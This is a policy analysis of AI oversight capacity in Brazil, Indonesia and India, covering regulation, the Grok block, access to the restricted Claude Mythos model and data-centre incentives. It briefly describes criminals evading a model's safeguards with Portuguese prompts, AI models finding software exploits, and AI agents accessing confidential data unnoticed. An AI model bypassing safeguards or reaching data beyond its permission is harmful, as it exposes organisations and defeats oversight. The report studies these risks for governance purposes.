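Sector regulators have also acted on AI without the general law. TozziniFreire describes a medical council resolution, in force since 26 August 2026, that leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to the doctor and forbids AI from giving a diagnosis directly to a patient. Telecoms companies must follow eight principles when they use AI, including reliability and non-discrimination. The securities regulator set up a financial technology division in July 2026 whose tasks include developing guidelines for advanced computing tools. These bodies can check how a hospital or phone company uses AI. But a principle such as "reliability" does not specify a test or a pass mark, so inspectors still have to decide what counts as a violation.

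### A serious incident, step by step

Suppose the Senate's bill is in force and a Californian developer has released a new closed model. Three weeks later, the developer discovers that criminals have used prompts in Portuguese to get around the model's safeguards. They have used the model to empty accounts at a Brazilian bank and shut down part of an electricity distributor's network.

The bill would require the developer to report the attack, because it interrupted critical infrastructure and the model is on the market. Without the bill, the developer has no general duty to report AI incidents to Brazil. Existing rules require the bank to notify ANPD within three working days if a leak of personal data could seriously harm its customers, but the bank may not know that the criminals used AI.

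The first difficulty is knowing where to send the report. The Central Bank supervises the bank, and Aneel, the electricity regulator, supervises the distributor. Neither supervises the company whose safeguards failed, so that part of the case would probably fall to ANPD. A developer in California may not know any of this, or even which Brazilian companies the criminals attacked. ANPD could largely solve the problem with a single reporting address and a rule requiring it to forward each report within hours. The regulations under the bill would have to provide for this.

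Checking the report would be much harder. Aneel can get the distributor's records, and the Central Bank can trace the stolen money, but neither agency would learn whether the same prompts still work or how many others would work too. To find out, someone would have to run the prompts many times on the exact version that the criminals used, then try variations. If ANPD tested the public version after the developer had changed it, a refusal could mean that the developer had fixed the fault or had only blocked one wording.

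ANPD would need the original version, the records of the attack and preferably a copy without safeguards. Only the developer could supply them. Even if it did so the same day, ANPD has no established team to use them, and stronger legal powers would not fix that. ANPD could ask the University of São Paulo for help, but the researchers would need a contract, a confidentiality agreement and a secure place to work. In the meantime, ANPD would have to trust the developer's account of its own failure.

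ANPD could still order a suspension. Brazil can enforce such an order even against a powerful foreign company, as the Supreme Court showed when it blocked X for more than a month in 2024. But the developer could challenge the order in court, where ANPD would have to defend it with evidence that came mostly from the developer.

A warning to banks and electricity companies would need much less proof than a suspension. A mistaken warning might waste a day's work at each of them, while a mistaken suspension would cut off everyone in Brazil who uses the model. ANPD, the Central Bank and Aneel could agree on a procedure for such warnings without waiting for the Chamber to vote.

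## Indonesia's capacity to test and govern advanced AI

Indonesia has no general AI law and no lead authority for AI, according to an essay by Fitriani and Pandie in Nachiappan's *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific* (2026). The government plans to start with presidential regulations, which need the president's signature but no vote in parliament. This should be faster than Brazil's route, but the drafts still appear to be unsigned. Indonesia has strong powers to block online services, and in January 2026 it became the first country to block the chatbot Grok. But finding out what a frontier model can do is much harder than blocking a chatbot, and Indonesia seems to be the least prepared of the three countries to do it.

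| Requirement | Indonesia in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model access | Open-weight models and the public versions of closed ones; anything more depends on the developer |
| Skilled staff | Some engineers with experience of local-language models; unclear whether the government has any testers |
| Computing power | Probably enough for most tests, though new US licence rules may slow purchases of chips |
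| Sound test methods | The International Network's main language tests left out Indonesian, and the planned rules rely on self-assessment |
| Legal power | Strong over online services that carry illegal content; no general duty on developers to test models |
| A way to act | Fast when the harm is visible; unclear for a technical finding |

### The unsigned regulations

In 2025 the communications ministry, Komdigi, published a white paper on a national AI roadmap and consulted the public on it. The OECD's *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) gives the roadmap's period as 2025–2029. The presidential regulation based on it covers 2026–2029, so the plan's start slipped by a year before it reached the president.

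Since then, officials have given conflicting accounts of its progress. On 22 June 2026 Reuters reported that the draft was awaiting President Prabowo Subianto's signature (*Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes*, 2026). The ministry had sent it, along with a second draft on AI ethics, to the State Secretariat, which handles the president's paperwork (Juwita, *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*, 2026). A month later the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, said officials were still drafting the roadmap regulation (RRI, *Indonesia Finalizes AI Roadmap and Data Protection Regulation*, 2026). A week after that he said the ministries had finished their review and only the president's approval remained (MLex, *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork*, 2026). Yet at the end of October the government was still "formulating" both the roadmap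 and the ethics rules (Antara News, *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare*, 2026). No news of a signature had appeared by early December.

Noer and Putra (2026), in *Consolidation Without Completion*, blame the delay on long negotiations between ministries and with outside groups. In July they expected both regulations by the end of the year if the ministries could agree. The president's office may have sent the drafts back, but this is a guess. Nezar has defended the roadmap's short period because a ten-year policy would be too slow to change, according to Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026). That is sensible, but if Prabowo signs in 2027, one of the plan's four years will already have passed.

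The draft roadmap is mainly a plan for using AI. Fitrianggraeni and Putri, of an Indonesian law firm, describe a task force under the communications minister that would coordinate ministries and align technical standards. The roadmap also proposes shared sandboxes for testing products, a state-backed AI investment fund, and quick projects such as screening for tuberculosis and predicting food prices.

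The ethics draft is closer to safety regulation. It sorts AI systems by risk, much as EU law does, and expects developers, companies, users and government bodies to assess themselves. Noer and Putra report that it relies more on voluntary compliance than on enforcement. According to Reuters, government bodies would also have to report AI-related risks, including misuse of biometrics, deepfakes and violations of intellectual property. These reports could reveal a faulty AI system used in welfare, but the draft would not require a Californian developer to tell the Indonesian government that its new model is good at hacking banks.

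Wahyudi Djafar, who wrote parts of the regulation, told Reuters that the American companies Meta, IBM and Microsoft had contributed to the drafting. Governments normally consult companies that understand the technology, but these companies also stand to benefit from assessing themselves.

### Why penalties need a law

A presidential regulation ranks below a statute. Indonesia's 2011 law on law-making allows criminal penalties only in statutes and regional regulations, which elected legislators must approve. Prabowo therefore can't use a presidential regulation to make releasing a dangerous model a crime. Presidential regulations can carry milder administrative sanctions. One from 2021 let officials withhold social assistance from people who refused a COVID-19 vaccine. The government could try something similar with AI companies, but withholding social assistance wouldn't affect a foreign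 developer, and the ethics draft leans towards voluntary compliance. KORIKA, which links AI researchers and industry, has urged the government to be careful with sanctions, according to VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations*.

The government intends to write a comprehensive AI law that fits with the laws on personal data and electronic transactions and a planned cybersecurity law. A statute could create criminal penalties and give a regulator firm legal grounds to demand test results from developers, but nobody knows yet whether this one will. MLex reports that the law is to follow once the presidential regulation is in place, so delays in signing the drafts probably delay the law too. *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future*, a 2026 Jakarta Post editorial, argues that executive orders and decrees alone are not enough for such a consequential technology.

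Komdigi may not be in a hurry to impose binding rules on companies. One of its directors general, Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, said in November that the minister wants to regulate the digital economy only when a market fails (Antara News, *Indonesia stresses tailored approach for digital economy regulations*, 2026). He was talking mostly about online shops and ride-hailing apps. The same principle would justify quite a lot of regulation of frontier AI, because a developer whose model makes hacking easier doesn't pay for the damage to Indonesian banks, which economists would call a market failure. But Komdigi would need evidence that a model makes hacking easier, and only a technical evaluation can provide it before an attack.

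### Who would do the work

Komdigi regulates online platforms and telecoms, and would lead on AI. The National Cyber and Crypto Agency (BSSN) protects critical infrastructure such as power grids. The police have a cybercrime directorate, and a 2025 law gave the armed forces a role in countering cyber threats. Fitriani and Pandie conclude that these mandates overlap and that nobody is clearly accountable. Noer and Putra add that Komdigi's draft rules cover areas that other ministries regulate, which is one reason the ministries have taken so long to agree.

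BSSN would be the natural agency to test AI models' hacking ability. In November the ministry was working with BSSN to prepare for attacks by AI agents and drafting rules on the subject, according to CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026). The national research agency, BRIN, could supply scientists, and KORIKA could find engineers in companies and universities, but neither can order a developer to do anything.

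Indonesia passed its data protection law in 2022, but nearly four years later it was still setting up the authority to enforce it. In July 2026 Nezar expected to finish the necessary regulation within two months. He said that the authority would be independent but report to the president through Komdigi, the ministry that promotes AI. Brazil's ANPD already had years of experience with foreign technology companies when Congress began to consider giving it AI powers, whereas Indonesia's authority will first have to learn to enforce data protection law.

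It is unclear how many people at Komdigi, BSSN or BRIN could test a frontier model, what budget they would have, or whether any of these agencies has tried. Neither Reuters nor Fitrianggraeni and Putri mention a testing body or budget in their accounts of the roadmap. Anyone considering funding an Indonesian institute should ask the agencies for this information first. The general picture is not encouraging. Noer and Putra describe regulators who are still developing the capacity to oversee AI, and sporadic training for civil servants. Some of that training comes from global technology platforms and introduces officials to AI and its uses, far short of teaching them to find a model's hidden abilities.

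The private sector has more relevant experience. In 2024 the telecoms company Indosat and the technology group GoTo launched Sahabat-AI, a language model for Indonesian. Its builders relied on Nvidia's technology and on partners in Singapore and India, but some of the Indonesians who worked on it presumably know how to adapt a model and check its answers in their own language. A government team could make a good start with three or four of them.

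Computing power is a smaller problem than recent news suggests. On 16 November the United States began requiring licences to export certain AI chips and servers to Indonesia, Brazil and three other countries, and Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to Indonesia, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). Indonesia's government has since urged data centres to check who their customers are and what they run. The export controls could seriously hurt companies that are building large data centres, but a testing team needs far less computing power. The 64 GPUs in the Indian example would use about 100 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, while Noer and Putra put Indonesia's data centre capacity at 600 megawatts, about 6,000 times as much. Most of that capacity doesn't run AI chips, but a team that couldn't find 64 GPUs in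 Jakarta could rent them abroad.

### The Grok block

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. On 10 January, Komdigi suspended access to Grok in Indonesia and demanded an explanation from X. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* cites Article 9 of a 2020 ministerial regulation as the legal basis. The article requires private online services to ensure that their systems don't contain or spread prohibited content. Komdigi therefore didn't need an AI law to suspend Grok. Malaysia also moved to block Grok (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*), and the Philippines announced a ban on 15 January.

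X Corp replied in a letter to the minister that it had strengthened Grok's technical safeguards, limited some features, tightened its internal policies and set up procedures for responding to incidents, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). On 1 February, about three weeks after the order, the ministry announced that it was restoring access "on a conditional basis and under strict supervision" (The Jakarta Post, 2026). The ministry could review the decision at any time.

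This was impressive enforcement. A ministry with no AI law got written commitments from a large American company in three weeks. Indonesia can't take all the credit, because governments from Europe to Asia were condemning Grok at the same time and some had opened inquiries. But the block, unlike a fine, stopped most ordinary users in Indonesia from making more of these images while X worked on a fix.

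It is unclear whether Komdigi tested the new safeguards before it restored access. One person could run a basic test of 3,000 varied prompts for forbidden images in 50 hours, or a little over a week, at one minute per prompt. If Grok produced no forbidden images, testers could be about 95% confident that the true failure rate for prompts like these is below 0.1% (roughly 3 ÷ 3,000). They would need photographs of consenting adults, and would have to include prompts in Indonesian and attempts to get around the filters. Without such a test, "strict supervision" means waiting for complaints, and some victims never learn that the images exist.

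Like ANPD in Brazil, Komdigi needed no evaluation to act on Grok, because anyone could see the images. A hidden ability, such as finding flaws in a bank's software, would need an evaluation to detect. It is also doubtful whether Article 9, which is about prohibited content, covers a dangerous ability that nobody has yet used in Indonesia.

Blocking would do little against such an ability even if it were legal, because it wouldn't stop a criminal abroad or anyone who had already downloaded an open-weight model. Blocking ChatGPT would also harm Indonesia far more than blocking Grok, because Indonesian companies build products on OpenAI's models. Without testers, the minister would have to rely on OpenAI's account of the danger to decide whether it justified that harm.

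### Putting deployment first

Fitriani and Pandie describe a strategy of deploying AI for development instead of trying to lead its development. This makes good sense because Indonesia makes no advanced chips and has little frontier research, so trying to catch up with California's AI companies would probably waste money that could go towards detecting tuberculosis or mapping floods. Noer and Putra argue that Indonesia could not enforce strict rules while regulators lack skills and most of the tools come from abroad. Officials who use AI every day may also learn where it fails.

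The draft roadmap claims that AI could raise Indonesia's gross domestic product by 12%, or $366 billion, by 2030. For $366 billion to be 12% of GDP, the economy would have to be about $3 trillion, roughly twice its present size, so at least the dollar figure looks too high. Derwin Suhartono, an AI professor at Bina Nusantara University in Jakarta, told Reuters that the government's execution so far is "all rhetoric".

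The main objection is that deployment makes testing more urgent. The government wants AI to help monitor kitchen hygiene in its $15 billion free-meals programme, in which tens of thousands of children suffered food poisoning last year. It also wants AI to help decide which poor households receive cash. Noer and Putra point to Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, in which an automated system wrongly told welfare recipients that they owed money because it averaged their incomes over time. A similar mistake in Indonesia could leave a family without money for food. Nezar himself has warned that errors by AI agents in banking could have "fatal consequences".

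Better tools also don't guarantee a better response. Indonesia had AI-supported disaster maps before the floods in Sumatra in late 2025, but Fitriani and Pandie describe the response as relatively weak and the death toll as high. An institute could produce excellent evaluations and have the same problem if no ministry had to act on them.

Indonesia's focus on deployment is a good reason not to build a frontier model, but it doesn't justify putting off testing. The government could begin with the products it buys. For instance, before officials rely on the kitchen monitor, they could compare its results with those of human inspectors in 400 kitchens, and refuse to pay for it if it misses too many dirty ones. Indonesia is already drafting a regulation on digital government that would standardise public procurement, so it could add a testing requirement there without waiting for the AI law.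 This work would also give the first testers practice.

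## Access to restricted models: the case of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, its most capable model, because it was so good at finding ways into other people's software. India's cyber agency, CERT-In, got access seven months later, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. There is no public sign that any Brazilian or Indonesian agency has access.

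### From the April launch to the June expansion

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. It is a general-purpose model, not built for hacking, but it can analyse large bodies of code well enough to find flaws that people have missed for decades. ThePrint's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026) describes one such flaw, a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, and exploited it without human help after the first instruction. It found thousands of "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's makers) across every major operating system and web browser.

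Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. No Indian organisation was in this first group.

India's government reacted quickly. On 23 April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met bank heads, the IT minister and officials from the Reserve Bank, and called the threat "unprecedented". Three days later CERT-In warned organisations to treat every newly disclosed flaw as exploitable within hours and to install critical fixes within a day. The electronics ministry was already asking Anthropic for access, and Free Press Journal reports that the software association Nasscom lobbied for it too.

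By late May India was testing some of its most sensitive financial and government software to see how well it would withstand Mythos, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, two of India's largest technology companies, tested their own products. Infosys wanted to prepare fixes for Finacle, which many banks use. It is unclear whether the companies used Mythos itself or other models.

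Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that fewer than ten Indian organisations, some in government and some private, had secured access. The sources did not name the organisations.

### Why the June and July accounts differ

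A month later, India appeared to have received no access. On 3 July, S. Krishnan of the electronics ministry said India was talking to its American counterparts about joining Project Glasswing (IANS, *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model*, 2026). On 13 July, he said access was still under negotiation (IANS, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost*, 2026).

Both accounts could be true. Anthropic required each new partner to meet its security requirements before using the model, so an organisation could be on the list in June and still be waiting in July. This seems to have happened to the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* (2026) named the agency among the new participants in June. Correio do Povo's *UE obtém acesso ao Mythos* reports that it got the model only in September,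 after months of negotiations. Krishnan may also have meant only the government's access, and one or two Indian companies may already have had theirs.

On 9 June Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 mostly for vetted organisations, according to the German broadcaster DW. Three days later the American government restricted access further by ordering the company to cut off every foreign national from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying.

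In late June, Anthropic won approval to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to IANS's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and institutions regained access first. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2026).

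The order does not fully explain India's wait. It covered Mythos 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so in principle a foreign partner could have kept using Mythos Preview. Krishnan still described American export restrictions as a hurdle on 13 July, two weeks after the Commerce Department had lifted the order's restrictions. He may have meant the wider approval process, or feared that the controls would return.

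Meanwhile, CERT-In set up a "war room" where staff used other models to find and fix flaws in software. Officials estimated that these models had 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities. Ten days earlier, Krishnan had said something different, that existing models could do 60–70% of the testing. Neither figure can have come from a direct comparison if CERT-In had never used Mythos. The missing 30–40% probably includes the hardest flaws to find, which a skilled attacker would value most.

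In early November ministry sources said that CERT-In now had Mythos and would use it slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". Caution is sensible, since the agency would presumably be giving a foreign company's model access to the code of sensitive Indian systems. But CERT-In's late access left it little time to prepare. Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, which means from December onwards. The first partners had almost eight months to prepare before then, and CERT-In had about one.

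### What Brazil and Indonesia received

Press reports named fourteen countries in the June expansion, but not Brazil or Indonesia. The list may be incomplete, because Anthropic mentioned more than fifteen. But in September, authorities in seven Latin American countries, including Brazil, were still reporting difficulty getting access to Mythos, according to Folha's *Brasil fica de fora de projetos avançados de OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026).

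In June, Danielle Ayres, who directs information security in the president's security office, said that Brazil was watching such models closely but did not consider itself vulnerable (Lacombe, 2026, *Brasil não é Estado frágil diante de ameaças digitais*). In September, *Incidentes cibernéticos batem recorde no sistema financeiro, e BC prepara medidas* (Shinohara, 2026) reported a record 68 cyber incidents in the financial system so far that year, 49 of them attempts to steal money, and said that the Central Bank was preparing new measures. These numbers suggest that Brazilian banks have many flaws to fix, though they don't show that attackers used AI.

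It is unclear whether Indonesia's communications ministry or national cyber agency has asked Anthropic for access to Mythos.

All three central banks may have learned second-hand about flaws that Mythos had found. *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Global Financial Security Concerns* (McCann, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May to brief finance ministries and central banks on them. The requests for briefings were linked to the Financial Stability Board, an international body to which all three countries belong. A briefing could warn Bank Indonesia about a flaw in a widely used product, but Indonesian banks couldn't use it to check the code they wrote themselves.

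Access may widen. Jornal 24 Horas' *Cyber Mission* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic announced a programme for defenders of electricity grids, water systems, transport and government platforms. A Brazilian power company seems a good candidate.

### Defending a system and evaluating a model

Using Mythos to protect software is different from finding out what Mythos can do. Suppose CERT-In runs Mythos on a payment app and it reports 40 genuine flaws. The agency can fix them, but it still doesn't know how many flaws the model missed, whether the model could combine the 40 into a successful attack, or how easily a criminal could get around the model's safeguards.

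Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview solved expert-level hacking challenges 73% of the time, ThePrint reports. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them. Mythos was also the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a professional about 20 hours. Before Fable 5 went on sale, the institute, the American government, private firms and Anthropic's own staff all helped test its safeguards.

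The American government has had both kinds of access. According to *Mythos* (Neri, 2026), an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Claude Mythos had found serious flaws in confidential American systems within hours.

| Country | Use of Mythos to defend its own systems | Government evaluation of Anthropic's restricted or new models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Companies from April; government systems by June | Tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch |
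| Britain | Some organisations before the June expansion | Tested Mythos Preview's hacking ability and Fable 5's safeguards |
| India | A few organisations chosen by June; CERT-In by November | None known |
| Brazil | Authorities still reporting difficulty in September | None known |
| Indonesia | None known | None known |

India therefore obtained Mythos as a tool for defence. CERT-In first aims to understand the model's capabilities and risks, and that work could grow into an informal evaluation, but the agency's job is to protect networks. There is no sign that the IndiaAI Safety Institute has Mythos. India also got the model long after launch, too late to influence the safeguards Anthropic released it with.

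CERT-In could turn some of its defensive work into an evaluation with little extra work. For example, staff could plant 100 known flaws in copies of government software and count how many Mythos finds. If it found 73, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. Staff could also run the substitute models on the same copies to check whether they are 60–70% as good as Mythos. Testing the safeguards would be harder, because staff would have to attack them and would probably need Anthropic's agreement.

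Defensive use also reveals little about how AI agents behave when they access things they shouldn't. In October CERT-In issued a critical alert about agents that had accessed confidential data, according to *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (The New Indian Express, 2026). None of the affected organisations had noticed until the company that provided the model told them.

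### What access depends on

Anthropic chooses the partners, looking for organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. It estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. India's instant payment system, UPI, handles over 18 billion transactions a month and easily meets that standard. Brazil and Indonesia also have payment and identity systems that serve more than 100 million people, so potential harm can't be the only criterion for access.

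An agency that can't show how it controls its contractors' accounts will probably wait longer for access. Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users reached Mythos through a contractor's systems on the day Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic found no sign that they had affected its own systems.

India may have some commercial influence over Anthropic. The company has an office in Bengaluru, and India accounted for 5.8% of its customers in 2025, according to Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*. That gives Anthropic a reason to stay on good terms with India's government, although India's commercial influence can't override American law.

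The American government can stop access even if Anthropic objects. The company expanded Project Glasswing after weeks of work with the government, and Indian officials had to negotiate with both. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the June order unprecedented. The order also affected ordinary customers. Anyone in India who had built a product on Fable 5 lost the model overnight for almost three weeks. Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards, and argued that such decisions need a transparent legal process. Anthropic was losing business, so it had an interest in objecting, but India had even less chance than Anthropic to contest the decision.

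Some companies coped by moving to Chinese models. The start-up Lindy, for instance, switched all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek. These models work for many products, but CERT-In estimates that they would not fully replace Mythos.

Friendly relations with the United States seem to help. TechCrunch said the June recipients were in "countries friendly to the U.S.", according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. India was the only middle-income country among the fourteen that the press named. It belongs to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so access doesn't require a formal military or intelligence alliance.

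In February 2026 India had joined Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and chips to data centres. Krishnan signed the declaration. In Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026), Pranay Kotasthane of the Takshashila Institution said that membership could give Indian firms preferential access to computing power, models and markets.

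The evidence for this is thin so far. India signed before Anthropic announced its first partners but did not get access in April. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were also members, but neither was among the countries named in June. Membership and India's separate AI partnership with the United States may have made the later talks easier, but neither gave India quick access to Mythos.

### Whether the restriction was fair

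In April Anthropic had good reasons to keep the group small. A model that finds flaws in every major operating system is as useful to attackers as to defenders. In June the company said that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Finding flaws had also become easier than fixing them. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, and checking, reporting and patching them became the bottleneck.

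Countries without Mythos still benefit from this work, because a bank in Jakarta uses many of the same browsers and operating systems as a bank in New York. When Google fixes its browser, the Indonesian bank gets the fix for free. It has to install the fix quickly, though, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that ThePrint cites, puts the average time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation at under a day in 2026, down from 2.3 years in 2019. A bank that takes a month to install updates could therefore be in more danger for a while because organisations elsewhere have Mythos.

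Software that only one country uses gets no such help. Kazim Rizvi, founder of the Indian think tank The Dialogue, told ThePrint that a model like Mythos could find mediocre flaws across Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, and a connected financial data system within hours, and would not need a single catastrophic one. Apple and Microsoft have little reason to look for flaws in these systems. Rizvi called the exclusion of Indian industry "a security and sovereignty concern". His concern is reasonable, because Indians faced the risk without any say in who received the protection.

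An anonymous industry expert quoted by ThePrint argued that attackers target ordinary banking software, so its makers should keep attacking their own products and fix them faster, whether or not India has its own advanced model. CERT-In's war room did some of this with the models it had. Mythos would also be of little use to an agency with nobody to make the fixes.

Even so, it is hard to justify India's national cyber agency going seven months without Mythos when the country has 1.4 billion people, though it is unclear how much of the delay was due to Anthropic, Washington or India itself. Anthropic appears to accept part of the criticism, since it said in October that its tools had not yet reached enough of the defenders who need them. Security is an even weaker reason to exclude evaluators. A dozen government testers, using the model through an interface that Anthropic monitors, would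 add much less risk than another 150 organisations.

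## Whether weak oversight draws AI work across borders

If Brazil can't test a frontier model, a company might want to do its riskier work there. It could train models in Brazil, or rent Brazilian computing power from abroad. It could sell Brazilians a product with fewer safeguards or less documentation than Europeans get, or test and launch its products in Brazil first. People call all of these regulatory arbitrage, but each needs its own evidence, since a company that builds in Brazil because electricity is cheap isn't avoiding any AI rule.

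### When a move pays

A company that moves may save on compliance and collect incentives, such as tax breaks or cheaper power. Against this, it has to pay for the move, and it may lose access to a market whose rules it has broken. It gains from moving if

S + I > M + pV

where S is the saving on compliance, I is the value of the incentives, M is the cost of moving, p is the chance of losing a market because of the move, and V is the profit from that market. The expected loss of market access is p × V.

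The figures below are invented. They are in millions of dollars, for a developer deciding where to run one large training project.

| Situation | Compliance savings | Incentives | Moving costs | Expected loss of market access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rule applies where the developer trains; small tax break abroad | 30 | 40 | 60 | 0 | Moves (70 > 60) |
| Safety rule applies where the developer sells; small tax break abroad | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 | Stays (40 < 60) |
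| Safety rule applies where the developer sells; large tax break abroad | 0 | 100 | 60 | 0 | Moves (100 > 60) |
| Developer moves and also ignores the rule where it sells; small tax break abroad | 30 | 40 | 60 | 200 (a 10% chance of losing 2,000) | Stays (70 < 260) |

Weak oversight changes the developer's decision only when the safety rule depends on where the model is trained. Without the $30 million saving, the developer would stay at home. It also moves when offered the large tax break. A newspaper might blame the destination's weak AI laws for that move, but the developer would have moved without them. Calling a real move safety arbitrage therefore requires some reason to think the company would have stayed if both places had the same rules.

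The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine such a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict the model's sale. A developer with a turnover of $30 billion would face a maximum fine of $900 million. Moving its servers from Ireland to India would not exempt it from the rule unless it also left the European market.

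The developer could also ignore the rule and hope that nobody enforces it. If this saves $30 million and the maximum fine is $900 million, the gamble pays off only when the chance of that fine is below 30 ÷ 900, or about 3.3%, even before counting the risk of lost sales. But the developer can do this just as easily in Dublin as in Mumbai, so even weak European enforcement gives it no reason to move.

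Brazil's AI bill would also apply to companies that sell in Brazil, although its maximum fine per violation is less than the saving in this example. Rules on the use of AI are equally hard to escape by moving. An Indian bank still answers to the Reserve Bank of India even if its chatbot runs on servers in Jakarta.

A developer can move to another country to escape rules about the work itself, such as a limit on the size of training runs or a duty to let inspectors into a data centre. Few countries have rules like these, so developers now have little to escape by moving. A treaty that restricted training would give them more reason to move.

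### Tax and power behind the new data centres

Good evidence that safety rules had driven training abroad would show that a developer moved a training run soon after a new rule, that documents gave the rule as the reason, and that the destination had no better offer on tax, power or chips. There seems to be no public case like this involving India, Brazil or Indonesia, though all three have a strong interest in attracting data centres.

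In her budget speech on 1 February 2026, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to the world from Indian data centres. The companies have to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. The tax holiday doesn't depend on whether anyone has tested the models that run in the data centres.

Even the tax holiday can't explain all the investment. Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam in October 2025, and Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for India that December. Both announcements came before the budget, although the companies may have expected some help. India's huge market is a much more obvious attraction than its weak testing of frontier models.

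Brazil's scheme, Redata, began as a provisional measure, which takes effect at once but expires unless Congress approves it. Canal Solar, a Brazilian energy publication, lists the government's aims as private investment, lower operating costs, the return of data hosted abroad and digital sovereignty. It reports that the measure lapsed on 25 February 2026. Congress then passed a bill with the same purpose, and President Lula signed it on 15 September.

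Redata is therefore now law. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil*, a notice from the lower house, it suspends several federal taxes on data-centre equipment, whether companies buy the equipment in Brazil or import it. It explicitly covers the training and running of AI models. In return, a company must:

- get all its electricity from renewable or low-emission sources;
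- offer at least 10% of the capacity it installs under the scheme to the domestic market, or to public bodies or research institutions, or else spend extra money on research;
- invest 2% of the value of the equipment in Brazil, with at least 40% of that going to digital projects in the poorer North, Northeast and Centre-West.

None of the listed conditions concerns AI safety, so a company could train a model with dangerous hacking abilities in a Redata data centre and keep its tax break as long as it met the electricity requirements.

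The benefit may also be smaller than it looks. *Lula sanciona incentivo que pode levar a corrida bilionária por data centers* (Neves, 2026) describes a five-year suspension of federal taxes. But the law firm Machado Meyer, writing about the bill, pointed out that relief from most of these taxes lasts only until 31 December 2026 because of Brazil's wider tax reform. Relief from import tax continues for the five years. A company that had not ordered its equipment when Lula signed the law had three and a half months to get the full benefit.

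Electricity mattered almost as much as tax in the debate, and neither side was arguing about frontier AI. Brasscom's *Carta Aberta ReData* (2026), an open letter from the technology industry, asked senators to allow natural gas, nuclear power and biomethane because data centres run continuously. The law firm BMA explains in *Redata* (2026) that the Senate's final wording, "renewable or low-emission", leaves room for natural gas. MLex's *Brazil approves data center bill with tax incentives for foreign firms* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the environmental safeguards are vague, particularly for Indigenous and riverside communities.

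Conversely, the wish for data centres may weaken oversight. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy drafting the Chamber's version of the AI bill, also wrote its version of Redata. In the Senate, Eduardo Gomes was in charge of both bills, according to BNamericas' *From batteries to underground data centers*. Redata passed the Chamber in February and the Senate in September, while the AI bill has been in the Chamber since March 2025. Moratto (2026), in *Senado aprova R$ 5,2 bilhões em incentivos para data centers*, puts the tax revenue lost to Redata at R$5.2 billion (about $950 million), which is about fifty times what Brazil's AI plan sets aside for regulation and governance.

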